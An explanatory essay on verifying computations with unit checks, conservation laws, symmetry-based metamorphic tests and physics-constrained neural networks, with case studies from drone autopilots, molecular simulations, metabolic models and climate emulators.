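The simplest way to run a unit check on code is to attach a unit to every number, as the Python library Pint does. Adding 3 metres to 2 seconds raises an error, while adding 3 metres to 20 centimetres gives 3.2 metres, because Pint converts between units of the same dimension. For the same reason, it will convert a torque into joules, even though torque and energy are different quantities.

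Some programming languages check dimensions before the program runs. *Decidable By Construction* (2026) gives the example of F − ma, which should be zero if a simulated object obeys Newton's second law. The compiler accepts this expression because force and mass times acceleration have the same dimension, and it rejects the expression if the programmer replaces acceleration with velocity. It would also accept F − 2ma, because the incorrect factor of 2 doesn't change the dimension. Showing that the residual, the computed value of F − ma, measures a real violation of physics also requires the physical law itself and an estimate of the numerical error.

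The main drawback of these tools is the labelling they require. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that programmers who use a unit library have to label every variable, and that the libraries either slow the program down or check only some expressions. No popular open-source drone software used such a library at the time.

### Searching 850,000 lines of drone software

Taylor and colleagues built SA4U to find unit errors in existing code that nobody has labelled. They looked at drones, where an earlier study of software bugs had found that more than 10% were unit errors and that over 30% of those caused crashes.

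One known bug in ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot, was in a function that predicts how close the drone will come to an obstacle. The function multiplied a speed in metres per second by a time to get metres, then subtracted the result from a position in centimetres, so the drone could fail to detect that it would pass too close. Both quantities are lengths, so their exponent vectors match and a check on dimensions alone misses the error. NASA lost its $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter to an error of this kind, in which developers failed to convert between metric and imperial units.

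SA4U catches such errors by adding two labels to the vector. The first is the size of the unit as a power of ten, so a metre has 0 and a centimetre has −2. Multiplying two quantities means adding these labels, just as with the exponents, so the equations stay linear. The second label is the frame of reference, which records how someone took the measurement. *Dimensional Analysis Made Easy* (Taylor, 2024) gives the example of an altitude, which may be the height above the launch site or above the ground.

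SA4U gets its labels from two places. Drones exchange messages with their pilots' computers in a standard format, and the files that define the format give each field's unit. The format itself causes confusion because more than 450 fields are in metres and 35 are in centimetres. For other variables, SA4U runs the software in a flight simulator and compares the recorded values with quantities whose units it knows. If a variable always stays close to the simulated altitude in metres, SA4U labels it as an altitude in metres. It then passes all the resulting constraints to a theorem prover and reports an error if they can't all be true at once.

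Scanning ArduPilot's 848,562 lines took about 37 minutes. In ArduPilot and a second autopilot, PX4, the tool found 14 previously unreported bugs. Phys, an older tool that guesses units from variable names, found none of them. Frames of reference were involved in 12 or 13 of the bugs (the paper's table and text give different counts), and only two depended on different units for the same dimension. So most of the tool's success came from the extra labels, and an ordinary dimension check would probably have found very few of them.

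To estimate precision, Taylor and colleagues examined SA4U's output for five randomly chosen files. Of 32 reports, 20 were true errors, a precision of about 63%, though some reports were duplicates. Many false reports came from wrong unit labels. For example, SA4U could label the variable emergency_mode_alt as centimetres when it held metres. Others arose because SA4U did not recognise a function that converts one unit into another. SA4U found five of six known bugs, but its overall recall can't be calculated because nobody knows how many unit errors the code contains.

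These 14 bugs are some of the best evidence that a unit check can find what people miss. The developers of both popular autopilots test their code but had missed these bugs. Most of the bugs involved several functions. Taylor and colleagues suggest that simple manual tests expose unit errors inside a single function, while a programmer who calls someone else's function may misunderstand which unit it expects. A check that traces unit labels through the whole program can find such mismatches between functions.

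The advantage is probably smaller in a short derivation, because physicists check units themselves. In *Sensemaking of physics equations*, Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 physicists at one university about dimensional analysis and four other ways of making sense of equations. The physicists called these methods indispensable and rated dimensional analysis as easier for students than studying limiting cases.

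### Dimensional analysis in a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the definitions. Bobbin and colleagues wrote the rules of dimensional analysis in a proof assistant called Lean 4. They defined a dimension as a function that assigns an exponent to each base dimension, and proved that multiplying dimensions obeys the expected laws, such as that order doesn't matter. A physical variable carries its dimension as part of its type, and addition is defined only for two variables of the same type.

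Lean was stricter than a physicist would want. It at first rejected F = ma because "force" and "mass times acceleration" are different expressions, even though their exponents are equal. Bobbin and colleagues had to add a conversion step that proves the two dimensions equal, and a procedure that usually finds the proof automatically. They then defined the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard formula for the energy between two molecules, and proved that the energy is zero at the distance where it should be and that the force formula is the correct derivative of the energy. Those two proofs check more than units and would catch some wrong numerical factors.

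Even so, the result depends on the definitions. The paper's table of units correctly gives Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, in kilograms times square metres per square second per kelvin. The code printed in the paper leaves out the kilogram, both in the constant's stated dimension and in its value. Because the two match, Lean reports no error. But the constant times a temperature then has the dimension of a squared speed, so Lean would reject the physically valid step of adding it to an energy and accept the invalid step of adding it to a squared speed.

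### Seeded unit errors in biomedical calculations

A benchmark of biomedical calculations called *BioDimBench* tests unit checks on the kind of answer that language models give. It has 500 problems about matters such as doses, dilutions and growth, generated from templates, and 3,000 candidate solutions. The wrong solutions contain five types of seeded error:

- a mistake in the arithmetic
- a wrong formula
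- a wrong unit
- a faulty conversion
- a plausible number with the wrong unit attached

A checker that compared only the final number with the right answer had a recall of 60%. It missed two of the five types of error, wrong units and plausible numbers with wrong units. If the five types were equally common, as the totals suggest, these two make up the missing 40%, and the checker caught every arithmetic, formula and conversion error. A checker that compared both the number and the unit caught every error.

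The checker got a perfect score because every seeded error changed either the number or the unit, and it had the correct value of both. An overseer without the right answer can check only the unit. A dose that is a thousand times too large but still labelled in milligrams would pass, as would most arithmetic errors. Of the five error types, a unit check alone might catch little more than the two that involve a wrong unit. The benchmark also doesn't show how often real models make such errors, because its errors came from templates.

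It makes sense to compare units with a program rather than a neural network. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) found that a neural checker handled changes of wording well but did not recognise different ways of writing the same physical quantity, such as 5 mg and 0.005 g. A unit library converts both to a common form and compares them exactly.

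### When a model assigns the dimensions

A problem written in ordinary language doesn't come with exponent vectors, so a person or program has to supply them. Increasingly, a language model does this, including when developers build unit checks into step-by-step verifiers or training rewards. An early example, *VerityMath* (2023), had a model state the units in its solutions to maths problems, and warned that these units might not always be accurate.

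A single wrong dimension vector can reverse the results of a check. Suppose a model assigns g in the pendulum formula the dimension of a speed, (0, 1, −1), instead of an acceleration. L/g then has the dimension of a time, so the check accepts the wrong formula 2πL/g and flags the correct 2π√(L/g). This risk is greatest when one model supplies both the formula and the vectors, because the same error can produce a wrong formula and the wrong vector that makes it pass.

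Cheng and colleagues' system, AI Buckingham, has a safeguard against this. A language model reads a description of a physical problem, lists the quantities and proposes a vector for each. A second model call compares the proposals with entries from a database of 247 physical quantities and can send them back for correction. Ordinary software then builds the matrix D and computes the dimensionless groups, so the language model does none of the algebra.

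Cheng and colleagues tested this step in 600 trials with three small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, which are now far behind the best models. Each of the ten problems had an original wording and a harder one that described a quantity without naming it. A trial succeeded only if the quantities and their vectors matched a reference and the review passed.

| Model proposing the dimensions | Success at first review | Success after one correction |
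|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.5% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 97% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.5% | 98.5% |

The weakest model made some crude mistakes, such as assigning a temperature difference the dimension of time. It also had trouble with quantities that have no common name. For example, it left out the extra factor of length when finding the dimensions of a squared speed integrated over a distance.

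GPT-5 mini made a subtler mistake in a problem about a conducting fluid flowing through a magnetic field. It took the symbol η to mean magnetic diffusivity instead of electrical resistivity, a related quantity that physicists also write as η. Their dimensions are quite different, since diffusivity is an area divided by a time and doesn't involve electric current, as resistivity does. The model used the retrieved definitions to correct itself.

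If the mistake had gone through, it would have severely affected the check. With the correct vectors, one of the dimensionless groups is B²h²/(ημ), which compares the magnetic force with friction. Here B is the magnetic field, h the width of the duct and μ the fluid's viscosity. With the wrong vector for η, the magnetic field would be the only quantity containing electric current, so nothing could cancel the current and the field couldn't appear in any group. The check would then flag every correct formula that depends on the field, and it would accept formulas containing ηρ/μ, where ρ is the density, although that is not dimensionless when η is a resistivity. The theorem gives two groups either way, so counting them wouldn't have revealed the mistake. The results might not have revealed it either, because the flow in this dataset barely depended on the magnetic field.

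The review itself had errors. Of the 600 trials, 31 still failed at the end. Six of these, all on the problem about rough surfaces, failed because of problems with the reviewer's corrections or the records it cited, even though the model had assigned every dimension correctly. The published figures don't show how many of the other 25 had wrong vectors that the reviewer approved, which is what an overseer would most want to know.

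Stronger models will make fewer mistakes of this kind, but an overseer can also take the dimension vectors from a source the model under test does not control, such as the message definitions that SA4U reads or a problem statement that gives a unit for every input. When no such source exists, it helps to print the assigned dimensions beside the result of the check. A physicist can read six vectors much faster than a derivation, and would probably notice if the dimensions assigned to resistivity left out electric current.

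## What can conservation laws and symmetries reveal about a computation?

Conservation laws and symmetries can be used to check the numbers a computation produces, while a unit check covers only the formula. They can therefore expose errors that leave the units intact, such as a wrong sign in one line of a simulation. Such tests have revealed errors in published molecular and metabolic models. However, a computation can keep every total constant and still describe the wrong system.

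### From a conservation law to a test

Mass and energy don't appear from nothing or vanish. The amount inside a region changes only when some of it crosses the boundary or when a source inside the region, such as a heater, adds some. A program can turn this into a sum:

residual = (final total − initial total) − (inflow − outflow) − net sources.

Suppose a simulated lake holds 500 million litres of water at the start of a week and 508 million at the end. Rivers and rain bring in 45 million litres, and 36 million leave through the outlet and by evaporation. The lake should have gained 9 million litres but gained only 8 million, so the residual is −1 million. The program flags the run if the size of the residual exceeds the tolerance. The flag doesn't identify the cause. The simulation may be losing water, or the check may omit water that seeps into the ground.

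Climate models can be checked with the same accounting. The sunlight that a simulated planet absorbs, minus the heat it radiates to space, must equal the gain in heat stored in its oceans, air, land and ice. Water that evaporates must fall again or stay in the air as vapour. The tolerance must be tight, because a leak too small to affect next week's weather can add up over simulated centuries. Separate accounts for the ocean and the atmosphere are more informative than a global total, which can balance by accident if the simulated ocean loses as much heat as the atmosphere wrongly gains.

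### A spring that gains energy

A weight on a spring shows what an energy check can and can't detect. Let the mass and the spring constant both be 1, with no friction. If x is the position and v the velocity, the energy is (x² + v²)/2, and it should never change. The simplest way to simulate the motion is the explicit Euler method, which advances in time steps of length h:

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hx

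Squaring both lines and adding them gives (1 + h²)(x² + v²), because the cross terms cancel. The energy therefore grows by a factor of 1 + h² at every step. With h = 0.1 that is only 1% a step, but after 100 steps the energy is 2.7 times its correct value.

The velocity Verlet method is a better choice because its energy error oscillates within narrow limits instead of growing. It updates the velocity by half a step, then the position by a full step, then the velocity by the other half. The table compares the two methods at time 10, after just over one and a half cycles, for a weight released from rest at x = 1. The tolerance is 1%.

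| Simulation | Energy relative to the start | Position (exact answer −0.84) | Energy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, h = 0.1 | 2.705 | −1.41 | Flag |
| Euler, h = 0.01 | 1.105 | −0.88 | Flag |
| Verlet, h = 0.1 | 0.999 | −0.84 | Pass |
| Verlet, h = 0.1, spring constant 2 instead of 1 | 0.995 | −0.02 | Pass |

The simulation with the wrong spring constant passes the energy check because it conserves energy well, although its position error is larger than that of either Euler result. The simulated spring is too stiff, so it oscillates about 41% faster.

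The simulation passes because the check computed the energy with the same wrong constant. If the check had taken the constant from the specification, the computed energy would have doubled by time 10, and the simulation would have failed. Like the dimensions in a unit check, the constants in an energy check should come from a source that the model under test doesn't control.

### A collision in which nothing collides

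Even with the right constants, conservation laws may not single out one answer. Suppose a 2 kg body moving at 3 m/s collides head-on with a 1 kg body at rest, and the collision is elastic, meaning no kinetic energy turns into heat. The total momentum is 6 kg m/s and the total kinetic energy is 9 joules, both before and after the collision.

In the correct answer, the heavy body continues at 1 m/s and the light one moves off at 4 m/s, so the momentum is 2 + 4 = 6 and the energy is 1 + 8 = 9. If a program reports that both bodies move at 2 m/s, the momentum is still 6 but the energy is only 6, so the answer fails the energy check. But both checks pass if the program reports the original velocities, 3 m/s and 0, as a simulation would if it failed to detect the collision.

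The check can exclude it only if someone thinks to add a condition that isn't a conservation law, such as that the heavy body can't end up moving faster than the light one in front of it.

In larger problems the conservation laws leave much more undetermined. If the two bodies move on a flat surface, their final velocities have four components, but momentum and energy supply only three conditions, so a range of wrong answers passes. In a simulation of 1,000 atoms, energy, momentum and angular momentum supply only seven conditions on the 6,000 position and velocity components at each moment.

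### Choosing a tolerance for molecular simulations

It's hard to say in advance how much the energy in a simulation of atoms and molecules should fluctuate. Merz and Shirts (2018) avoid the question in *Testing for physical validity in molecular simulations* by running the same simulation twice with different time steps. With Verlet and similar methods, the fluctuations are proportional to the square of the time step, so halving the step should cut them to a quarter. The energy of the simulated spring follows this pattern, varying by up to 0.25% with h = 0.1 and by about 0.06% with h = 0.05.

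Merz and Shirts tried the test on 1,000 argon atoms, using time steps from 4 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) down to an eighth of a femtosecond. To save time, molecular simulations usually ignore the forces between atoms beyond some distance, here one nanometre. When the program cut off the interaction abruptly, shorter steps did not reduce the fluctuations. When it shifted the energy to reach zero without a jump but still let the force jump, the fluctuations shrank roughly as expected at first, but stopped shrinking at a quarter of a femtosecond. The simulation passed at every step size only when the program faded out the force gradually.

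One comparison may not be enough. With the shifted version, the step-size error at long steps was large enough to hide the cutoff error. A failed test also doesn't identify the cause. Merz and Shirts list jumps in the force, imprecisely enforced bond lengths and a wrong integration method among the possible causes.

Many molecular simulations hold the temperature constant instead of the energy, and physics determines how the kinetic energy in them should vary around its average. A statistical test can check this variation, but with enough data it can also detect deviations too small to matter. An error of half a degree might pass with 1,000 samples and clearly fail with 10,000. For everyday use, Merz and Shirts suggest comparing the average and spread of the kinetic energy with their expected values and flagging differences of more than two or three standard errors.

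The spread of the kinetic energy matters because the average can be right even when the spread is wrong. In a simulation of 900 water molecules at 300 kelvin, the popular Berendsen method of temperature control kept the average close to 300, but the spread was the one expected at about 220 kelvin. The effect went beyond the kinetic energy. When the researchers simulated the water at two temperatures 8 degrees apart and estimated the difference from the energies and volumes, they got between 12.3 and 16.6 degrees.

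Since 2018, every major release of GROMACS, a widely used molecular simulation program, has had to pass a set of these tests. *physical_validation* (Merz, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) describes a software package that lets users run the tests on their own simulations.

### The flying ice cube

Temperature control has also produced one of the clearest cases of a correct total hiding a serious error. In a simulation, a thermostat is the part of the program that keeps the temperature near a target. The simplest kind multiplies all the velocities by the same factor after each step so that the total kinetic energy matches the target temperature. The Berendsen thermostat does this more gradually.

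In the 1990s researchers found that these thermostats can slowly move energy from molecules' vibrations into their motion through space. The molecules end up nearly frozen internally while the whole collection moves at high speed, so the effect is called the "flying ice cube". It violates the equipartition theorem, which says that in equilibrium each independent type of motion has the same average kinetic energy.

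Braun, Moosavi and Smit (2018), in *Anomalous effects of velocity rescaling algorithms*, worked out the cause with a single ethane molecule, which they treated as two balls on a spring:

1. As the bond vibrates, its energy switches back and forth between motion and stretching. The molecule's motion through space doesn't vary in this way.
2. When the bond is moving fast, the total kinetic energy is above the target, so the thermostat slows everything down. Much of the energy it removes comes from the vibration.
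3. When the bond is fully stretched, the vibration has almost no kinetic energy and the total is below the target. The thermostat speeds everything up, and nearly all the added energy goes into motion through space.

Repeating this many times leaves the vibration with no energy. With 50 ethane molecules the effect was weaker, but vibrations still had too little energy and the other motions too much. With the simplest thermostat, the effect disappeared only when the researchers made the time step over a thousand times shorter than usual.

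A check on the total kinetic energy can't detect the flying ice cube, because the thermostat sets that total. The check has to add up the energy of each type of motion separately. In general, a pass means little when the program forces the checked quantity to be right, which is also a concern with machine-learning models that have conservation laws built in.

Braun and colleagues show that the effect distorted one highly cited result. In 2007, researchers simulated benzene moving through MOF-5, a porous crystal. Their simulation matched the measured speed of diffusion only when the crystal's atoms could move. When they held the crystal rigid, benzene diffused about ten times faster. Other scientists cited this as a reason to distrust simulations with rigid crystals, which are quicker to run. Braun and colleagues reproduced the difference with the Berendsen thermostat, but it vanished when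 they repeated the simulations with two better thermostats.

The 2007 result had passed peer review and agreed with experiment. Some researchers said they were surprised by it, and a simulation with another model of the crystal had found little effect, but the conclusion remained influential for about a decade. An equipartition check would probably have flagged the rigid simulation at the start. Instead, Braun and colleagues found the error when they tried to replicate the study. They estimate that thousands of studies have used these thermostats and say nobody can tell how many contain similar errors.

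The thermostat they recommend, which picks a slightly different random target each time, passed all their tests. But when Merz and Shirts used it to simulate alcohol molecules that did not interact with one another, it put too much energy into the molecules' internal motion, even though the total temperature was correct in every run. *Addressing Dynamics at Catalytic Heterogeneous Interfaces with DFT-MD* reports severe flying-ice-cube effects with two common thermostats in catalyst simulations that compute forces from quantum mechanics.

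### A time step that researchers used for forty years

Equipartition checks have also cast doubt on the standard time step for simulating water. Most simulations treat the water molecule as rigid and assume that, without the fast vibrations, a time step of 2 femtoseconds is short enough. Researchers have worked this way for more than four decades. Asthagiri, Valiya Parambathu and Beck (2025), in *Consequences of the failure of equipartition*, found that the light hydrogen atoms make the molecule rotate back and forth about as fast as the missing vibrations. At 2 femtoseconds, the molecules' motion through space has a higher temperature than their rotation, and the simulated water takes up too much room. The error becomes negligible only at about half a femtosecond, which requires roughly four times as much computation.

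For a small protein in water, shortening the time step from 2 to 0.5 femtoseconds changed the main protein-water interaction energies by more than the reported energy difference between the protein's folded and unfolded forms. Some of this error may cancel when researchers compare the two forms, so their predictions about folding aren't necessarily wrong by the same amount. *Faster Sampling in Molecular Dynamics Simulations with TIP3P-F Water* confirms that the two temperatures drift apart at longer steps, although the direction depends on the integration method.

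Many experts had accepted the 2-femtosecond step, so this looks like a blind spot. But a few earlier papers had reported the same violation for pure water without changing common practice, so finding an error is of limited use unless people act on it.

### Metabolic models that make energy from nothing

In the molecular simulations, the total was correct, so it didn't reveal the errors in its parts. A metabolic model can instead be impossible as a whole even though every part balances.

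A metabolic model lists the chemical reactions available to a cell. Researchers use such models to predict, for example, how fast a bacterium will grow on a given food. The usual method, flux-balance analysis, requires the cell to use up each internal substance as fast as it makes it, then calculates the reaction rates that give the fastest growth. This enforces mass balance, but it doesn't ensure that each reaction runs in a direction thermodynamics allows.

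Fritzemeier, Hartleb and colleagues (2017), in *Erroneous energy-generating cycles in published genome scale metabolic networks*, give an example from two published bacterial models, with three transporters in the cell membrane:

1. The first carries a molecule of malate out of the cell together with two protons.
2. The second brings the malate back in along with a sodium ion.
3. The third pushes the sodium ion out and lets one proton in.

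The malate and the sodium are back where they started, but one proton has moved out of the cell. When it flows back in, it can drive the enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. The cycle can repeat indefinitely without food. Each transporter conserves matter, so checking the reactions individually reveals no error.

To test for such cycles, the program cuts off all food, adds a reaction that only uses up ATP, and calculates the highest rate at which that reaction can run. In a correct model the rate is zero. Fritzemeier and colleagues applied the test to ATP and 14 other ways cells store energy, and found that 238 of 350 published models, or 68%, could produce energy from nothing.

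| Database | Models that failed | How the models were made |
|---|---|---|
| BiGG | 3 of 79 | Mostly by hand or with substantial manual work |
| ModelSEED | 185 of 195 | Automatically, as drafts for people to improve |
| MetaNetX | 50 of 76 | Collected from several databases |

Fritzemeier and colleagues managed to repair 223 of the 238 models, and the repairs lowered the predicted maximum growth in 92% of these, typically by 25% or more.

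The low failure rate in BiGG suggests that careful experts already remove most of these cycles. For example, the builders of one detailed model of the bacterium *E. coli* switched off six reactions to prevent them. The test therefore seems to add little when experts have worked through a model thoroughly, but a great deal when software has produced the model without such work. Metabolic models built by a language model are probably closer to the second case, at least if no expert checks the reactions one by one.

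Removing the error can also create a new one. The repair program searched for the smallest set of reactions to remove, and its solution often removed the ATP-making enzyme. The model then passed the test, but the simulated cell could no longer get ATP from respiration. Fritzemeier and colleagues had to rule out that removal and search again.

Modellers have since adopted the test. *A computational knowledge-base elucidates the response of Staphylococcus aureus* reports that its starting model could charge 13 energy carriers with no food coming in, and *Exploring the metabolic profile of A. baumannii for antimicrobial development* applies the test to a model of another bacterium. Sometimes counting atoms is enough to expose an error. *Unveiling Metabolic Engineering Strategies by Quantitative Heterologous Pathway Design* describes a model, built by combining 108 others, that turned one molecule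 of glucose into 100 of acetate. Glucose has six carbon atoms and acetate has two, so one molecule of glucose can yield at most three of acetate.

A model that passes a check for physically impossible cycles can still be far from correct. In *Reconstruction of a Genome-Scale Metabolic Network for Shewanella oneidensis MR-1*, the first version of a model produced ATP at a rate of 1,000, the highest value the program allowed. The researchers corrected the directions of 92 reactions, which removed the impossible cycles and reduced the rate to 31.3. But according to earlier work, the model now got too little ATP from each unit of oxygen. Correcting that raised the rate to 54.5. The rate of 31.3 had therefore been more than 40% too low, and finding this error took knowledge of this particular bacterium.

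### Comparing a program with itself

Many computations have no obvious total to add up, and a program's output may be a single number. Testers may still be able to predict how that number should change when the input changes. They call a rule that predicts this a metamorphic relation, and the consistency checks on chess and forecasting programs used rules of this kind. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that calculates sines. Few people know the sine of 12, but it must equal the sine of π − 12, so a tester can run the program on both inputs and compare the results.

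Physical symmetries are a good source of these relations. Hiremath, Claus and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models*, tested a small program that calculates the kinetic energy of the ocean surface from sea height. The simulated ocean should wrap around, so that water leaving one edge of the map enters at the opposite edge, but one version of the program ignored this. Mirroring the map, swapping its two axes or changing the scale in suitable ways left the faulty version's energy unchanged, as it should, so these tests missed the error. Only shifting the whole map sideways or lengthwise, with the part that fell off one edge reappearing at the other, exposed the error by changing the energy.

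According to Hiremath and colleagues, people who build ocean models rarely test them systematically. They usually check by eye whether the output falls in the range they expect. The faulty program's output might well have passed that check.

### A fault that symmetry tests missed

*Metamorphic Testing of Programs on Partial Differential Equations* (Chen, Feng and Tse, 2002), an early case study, shows how much depends on choosing the right relation. It used a program that calculates the temperatures across a square metal plate whose edges are held at fixed temperatures. The program starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly until the temperatures almost stop changing. The researchers changed one variable name in the line that measures this change, so the program sometimes stopped too soon.

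They first tried special cases. If all four edges are at the same temperature, the whole plate should be at that temperature, and if the edge temperatures are symmetric, the temperatures inside should be too. The faulty program passed all these tests.

They then compared results on three successively finer grids. Each refinement should bring the answer closer to the truth, so the coarsest result can't lie between the other two. If it did, one of the finer results would be further from the truth than the coarsest. At the centre of the plate, the program gave 189.93 degrees on a 15 × 15 grid, 189.95 on a 31 × 31 grid and 188.66 on a 63 × 63 grid, which violates this relation. The relation failed at four of the nine points they compared, where the errors were only 0.2% to 0.7%. A failure is strong evidence of an error in the program but not proof, because a correct program may not improve at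 every point with every refinement.

A different symmetry would have exposed the same fault. If we rotate the plate by quarter turns and add the four solutions, every edge has the same total temperature, so the whole plate must also have that temperature. The temperature at the centre must therefore be the average of the four edge temperatures. The published results imply edges at 50, 100, 10 and 600 degrees, which average 190, so the program's answer for the centre on the finest grid was more than a degree too low.

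A direct balance check might have missed it. Once the temperatures are steady, each grid point should equal the average of its four neighbours, so the difference is a natural residual. But the error was spread so smoothly over the plate that the residual on the finest grid would have been only about 0.002 degrees, even at the centre, where the temperature was wrong by 1.3 degrees. The result would have passed even with a tolerance of 0.01 degrees. Setting a useful tolerance requires knowing how large the error can be for a given residual.

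### How many seeded errors do the relations find?

Larger experiments have measured the recall of metamorphic relations, though mostly outside physics. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, gave computer science students three hours of training and asked them to write relations for five programs, for tasks such as multiplying matrices and packing items into containers. The students produced 99 valid relations, which the researchers ran on thousands of copies of the programs, each with one seeded error.

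They compared the relations with two other ways of testing. One detected an error only if the program crashed, and the other used the correct program as an oracle. On average, three to six randomly chosen relations closed 90% of the gap between the two. Of the 99 relations, 19 closed at least 90% of the gap by themselves, while 14 closed less than 10%. Relations that tested different properties of a program generally did better together than a random selection. The students' relations also exposed three real errors in two of the original programs, both already published.

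These results are impressive, but all five programs have exact answers. A physical simulation has numerical errors, so checks of its relations must allow a tolerance and can miss small mistakes.

In *Metamorphic Runtime Checking of Applications without Test Oracles* (2014), Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues compared metamorphic relations with invariants that apply to a single run, such as a rule that a frequency is never negative. They seeded 1,772 errors in nine programs, mostly for machine learning and data analysis, and left out errors that made a program crash or give obviously absurd output. The relations caught 90.4% of the errors and the invariants 84.5%.

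Each method caught errors the other missed. When a faulty function skipped one item in a list, shuffling the list changed the result, so a metamorphic relation caught the error while the simple invariants still held. When a program subtracted a weight it should have added, a frequency became negative and broke an invariant, but the relations still held because the error affected every run in the same way. Similarly, mirroring the starting position in a spring simulation mirrors the whole motion whatever the spring constant is, so this test can't detect a wrong constant.

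Recall would probably be lower on a program that nobody has checked. The researchers' software inferred both the relations and the invariants from runs of the original programs. The researchers then added errors and tested the programs on the same inputs. An overseer who receives new code from a language model has no correct version from which to infer relations or invariants.

Together the two methods caught 95% of the errors, compared with the 98.5% expected if their misses had been independent. The invariants caught 84.5% of all the errors but only 48% (82 of 170) of those the relations missed. Errors that one method misses are evidently harder than average for the other to catch.

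## Do machine-learning models that obey physical laws predict better?

Sometimes they do, but a model can obey a law exactly and still predict badly, or break one and still score well. The checks described so far test a computation after it has run. Researchers who train neural networks to predict weather, molecular motion or chemical reactions can also build a law into the network itself. (A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the predictions match example data.)

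### Two ways to build in a law

A soft constraint adds a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

loss = data error + λ × squared residual.

The weight λ sets how much a violation adds to the training loss. The trained network usually still violates the law slightly, because a better fit to the data can outweigh a small penalty.

A hard constraint makes violation impossible. In the lake example, a network could predict only the inflow and outflow, and ordinary code could subtract outflow from inflow to get the change in volume. The water then always balances, but an error in a predicted flow carries over into the change in volume. If the network predicts an inflow of 50 million litres instead of 45 million, the calculated gain is 14 million litres instead of 9 million, and the residual is still exactly zero.

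### A tiny residual and a wrong answer

A physics-informed neural network solves an equation by training with a soft constraint, which penalizes the residual, the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation. Often its only data are the initial and boundary conditions, so it has to learn the solution mostly from the residual.

Suppose u is the fraction of a substance that has reacted. It starts at 0.01 and grows according to

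du/dt = 10u(1 − u),

so the reaction speeds up and then levels off. The table compares three candidate answers between time 0 and time 1, with λ = 1. The data error is the squared error in the starting value, and the residual is the difference between the two sides of the equation.

| Candidate | Data error | Average squared residual | Loss | u at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.996 |
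| Growth rate of 9 instead of 10 | 0 | 0.0185 | 0.0185 | 0.988 |
| u = 0 throughout | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The second candidate is never wrong by more than 0.13, while the third misses the whole reaction, yet the third has a loss 185 times smaller. The third satisfies the equation perfectly, because the equation allows a reaction that never starts, and it misses the starting value by only 0.01. The correct solution has an even lower loss, but training proceeds by small adjustments and can get stuck before reaching it.

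Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, saw a similar collapse. When the reaction was fast, their network predicted the same value everywhere. On a fast wave that travels without changing shape, the network's relative error was 90%. Training the same network on slow waves first and gradually raising the speed cut the error to 2%. The equation was in the loss both times, so the difference came from the training.

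An overseer could have noticed the failure with the fast wave, because the loss stayed high. Failures are harder to notice when the residual falls almost to zero but the solution is still far from the truth. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) defines failure this way. It argues that training stops too early, while the networks are still approaching the correct solution, and that they need the high-precision arithmetic of traditional numerical methods. If so, many of these failures are avoidable, but someone who saw only the tiny residual would still have accepted the wrong answer.

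### Whose energy does the network conserve?

Hard constraints avoid the trade-off between obeying physical laws and fitting data. In *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019) trained a network to learn a single function representing total energy, then calculated all motion from that function. Motion calculated this way must keep the function constant. Their network trained faster than an ordinary one and did better on new cases, and many researchers credited energy conservation.

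In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested whether Hamiltonian networks predict better because they conserve energy. They used simulated pendulums, some with several links and some with springs, and each network predicted motion over a period 20 times longer than any in its training data. The Hamiltonian networks predicted better than ordinary ones, but they conserved the true energy no better than ordinary networks with the same prediction error.

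The reason is that a Hamiltonian network conserves its own estimate of the energy, much as the simulated spring with the wrong constant conserved the wrong energy. Training compares only the predicted motion with the observed motion, and motion depends on the slope of the energy function. Small errors in the slope can add up to a large error in the energy.

Gruver and colleagues then added the ingredients of Hamiltonian networks to ordinary networks one at a time. Penalising an ordinary network for departing from Hamiltonian structure gave almost no benefit, even with the best penalty weight λ. Ordinary networks nearly matched the Hamiltonian ones when they were given a much simpler fact, that velocity is the rate of change of position, which left them only the acceleration to learn. A gap remained for pendulums described by angles, where the formula for the energy is simpler than the formulas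 for the motion and so easier to learn.

With friction, the plain Hamiltonian networks fitted the data poorly, because they enforced a law that no longer held.

### Exact conservation in a climate model

In large models, a few conservation laws may barely affect accuracy. In *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (2019), Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues trained networks to replace the part of a climate model that calculates clouds and rising air. Each network predicted more than 200 numbers for a column of air, and four totals had to balance: energy, water and two kinds of radiation.

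With a soft constraint, a larger penalty for violating the conservation laws reduced the violations but increased the prediction error. The hard-constrained network calculated four of its outputs from the laws. It satisfied them to about a billionth of a percent, and its average error was within 3% of the best unconstrained network's. Enforcing the laws this way neither improved average accuracy nor reduced it much, unsurprisingly, since four conditions leave most of the 200 outputs undetermined.

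The constraint did improve one total in the energy budget, but not the separate terms that make it up. The outputs calculated by subtraction had larger errors than the rest, as in the lake example, until Beucler and colleagues gave them more weight in training. Obeying the laws also does not guarantee good predictions for a climate warmer than the one in the training data.

Conservation is still worth having in climate models because, over a long simulation, the energy a network creates by mistake can exceed the extra energy trapped by greenhouse gases. Average error over individual time steps doesn't show this.

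### Weather forecasts that score well by being smooth

A traditional weather model solves the equations of air flow step by step. Since about 2022, neural networks trained on decades of past weather have matched or beaten such models on average error while running thousands of times faster. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) compares one of these networks, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, with the European weather centre's physics-based model.

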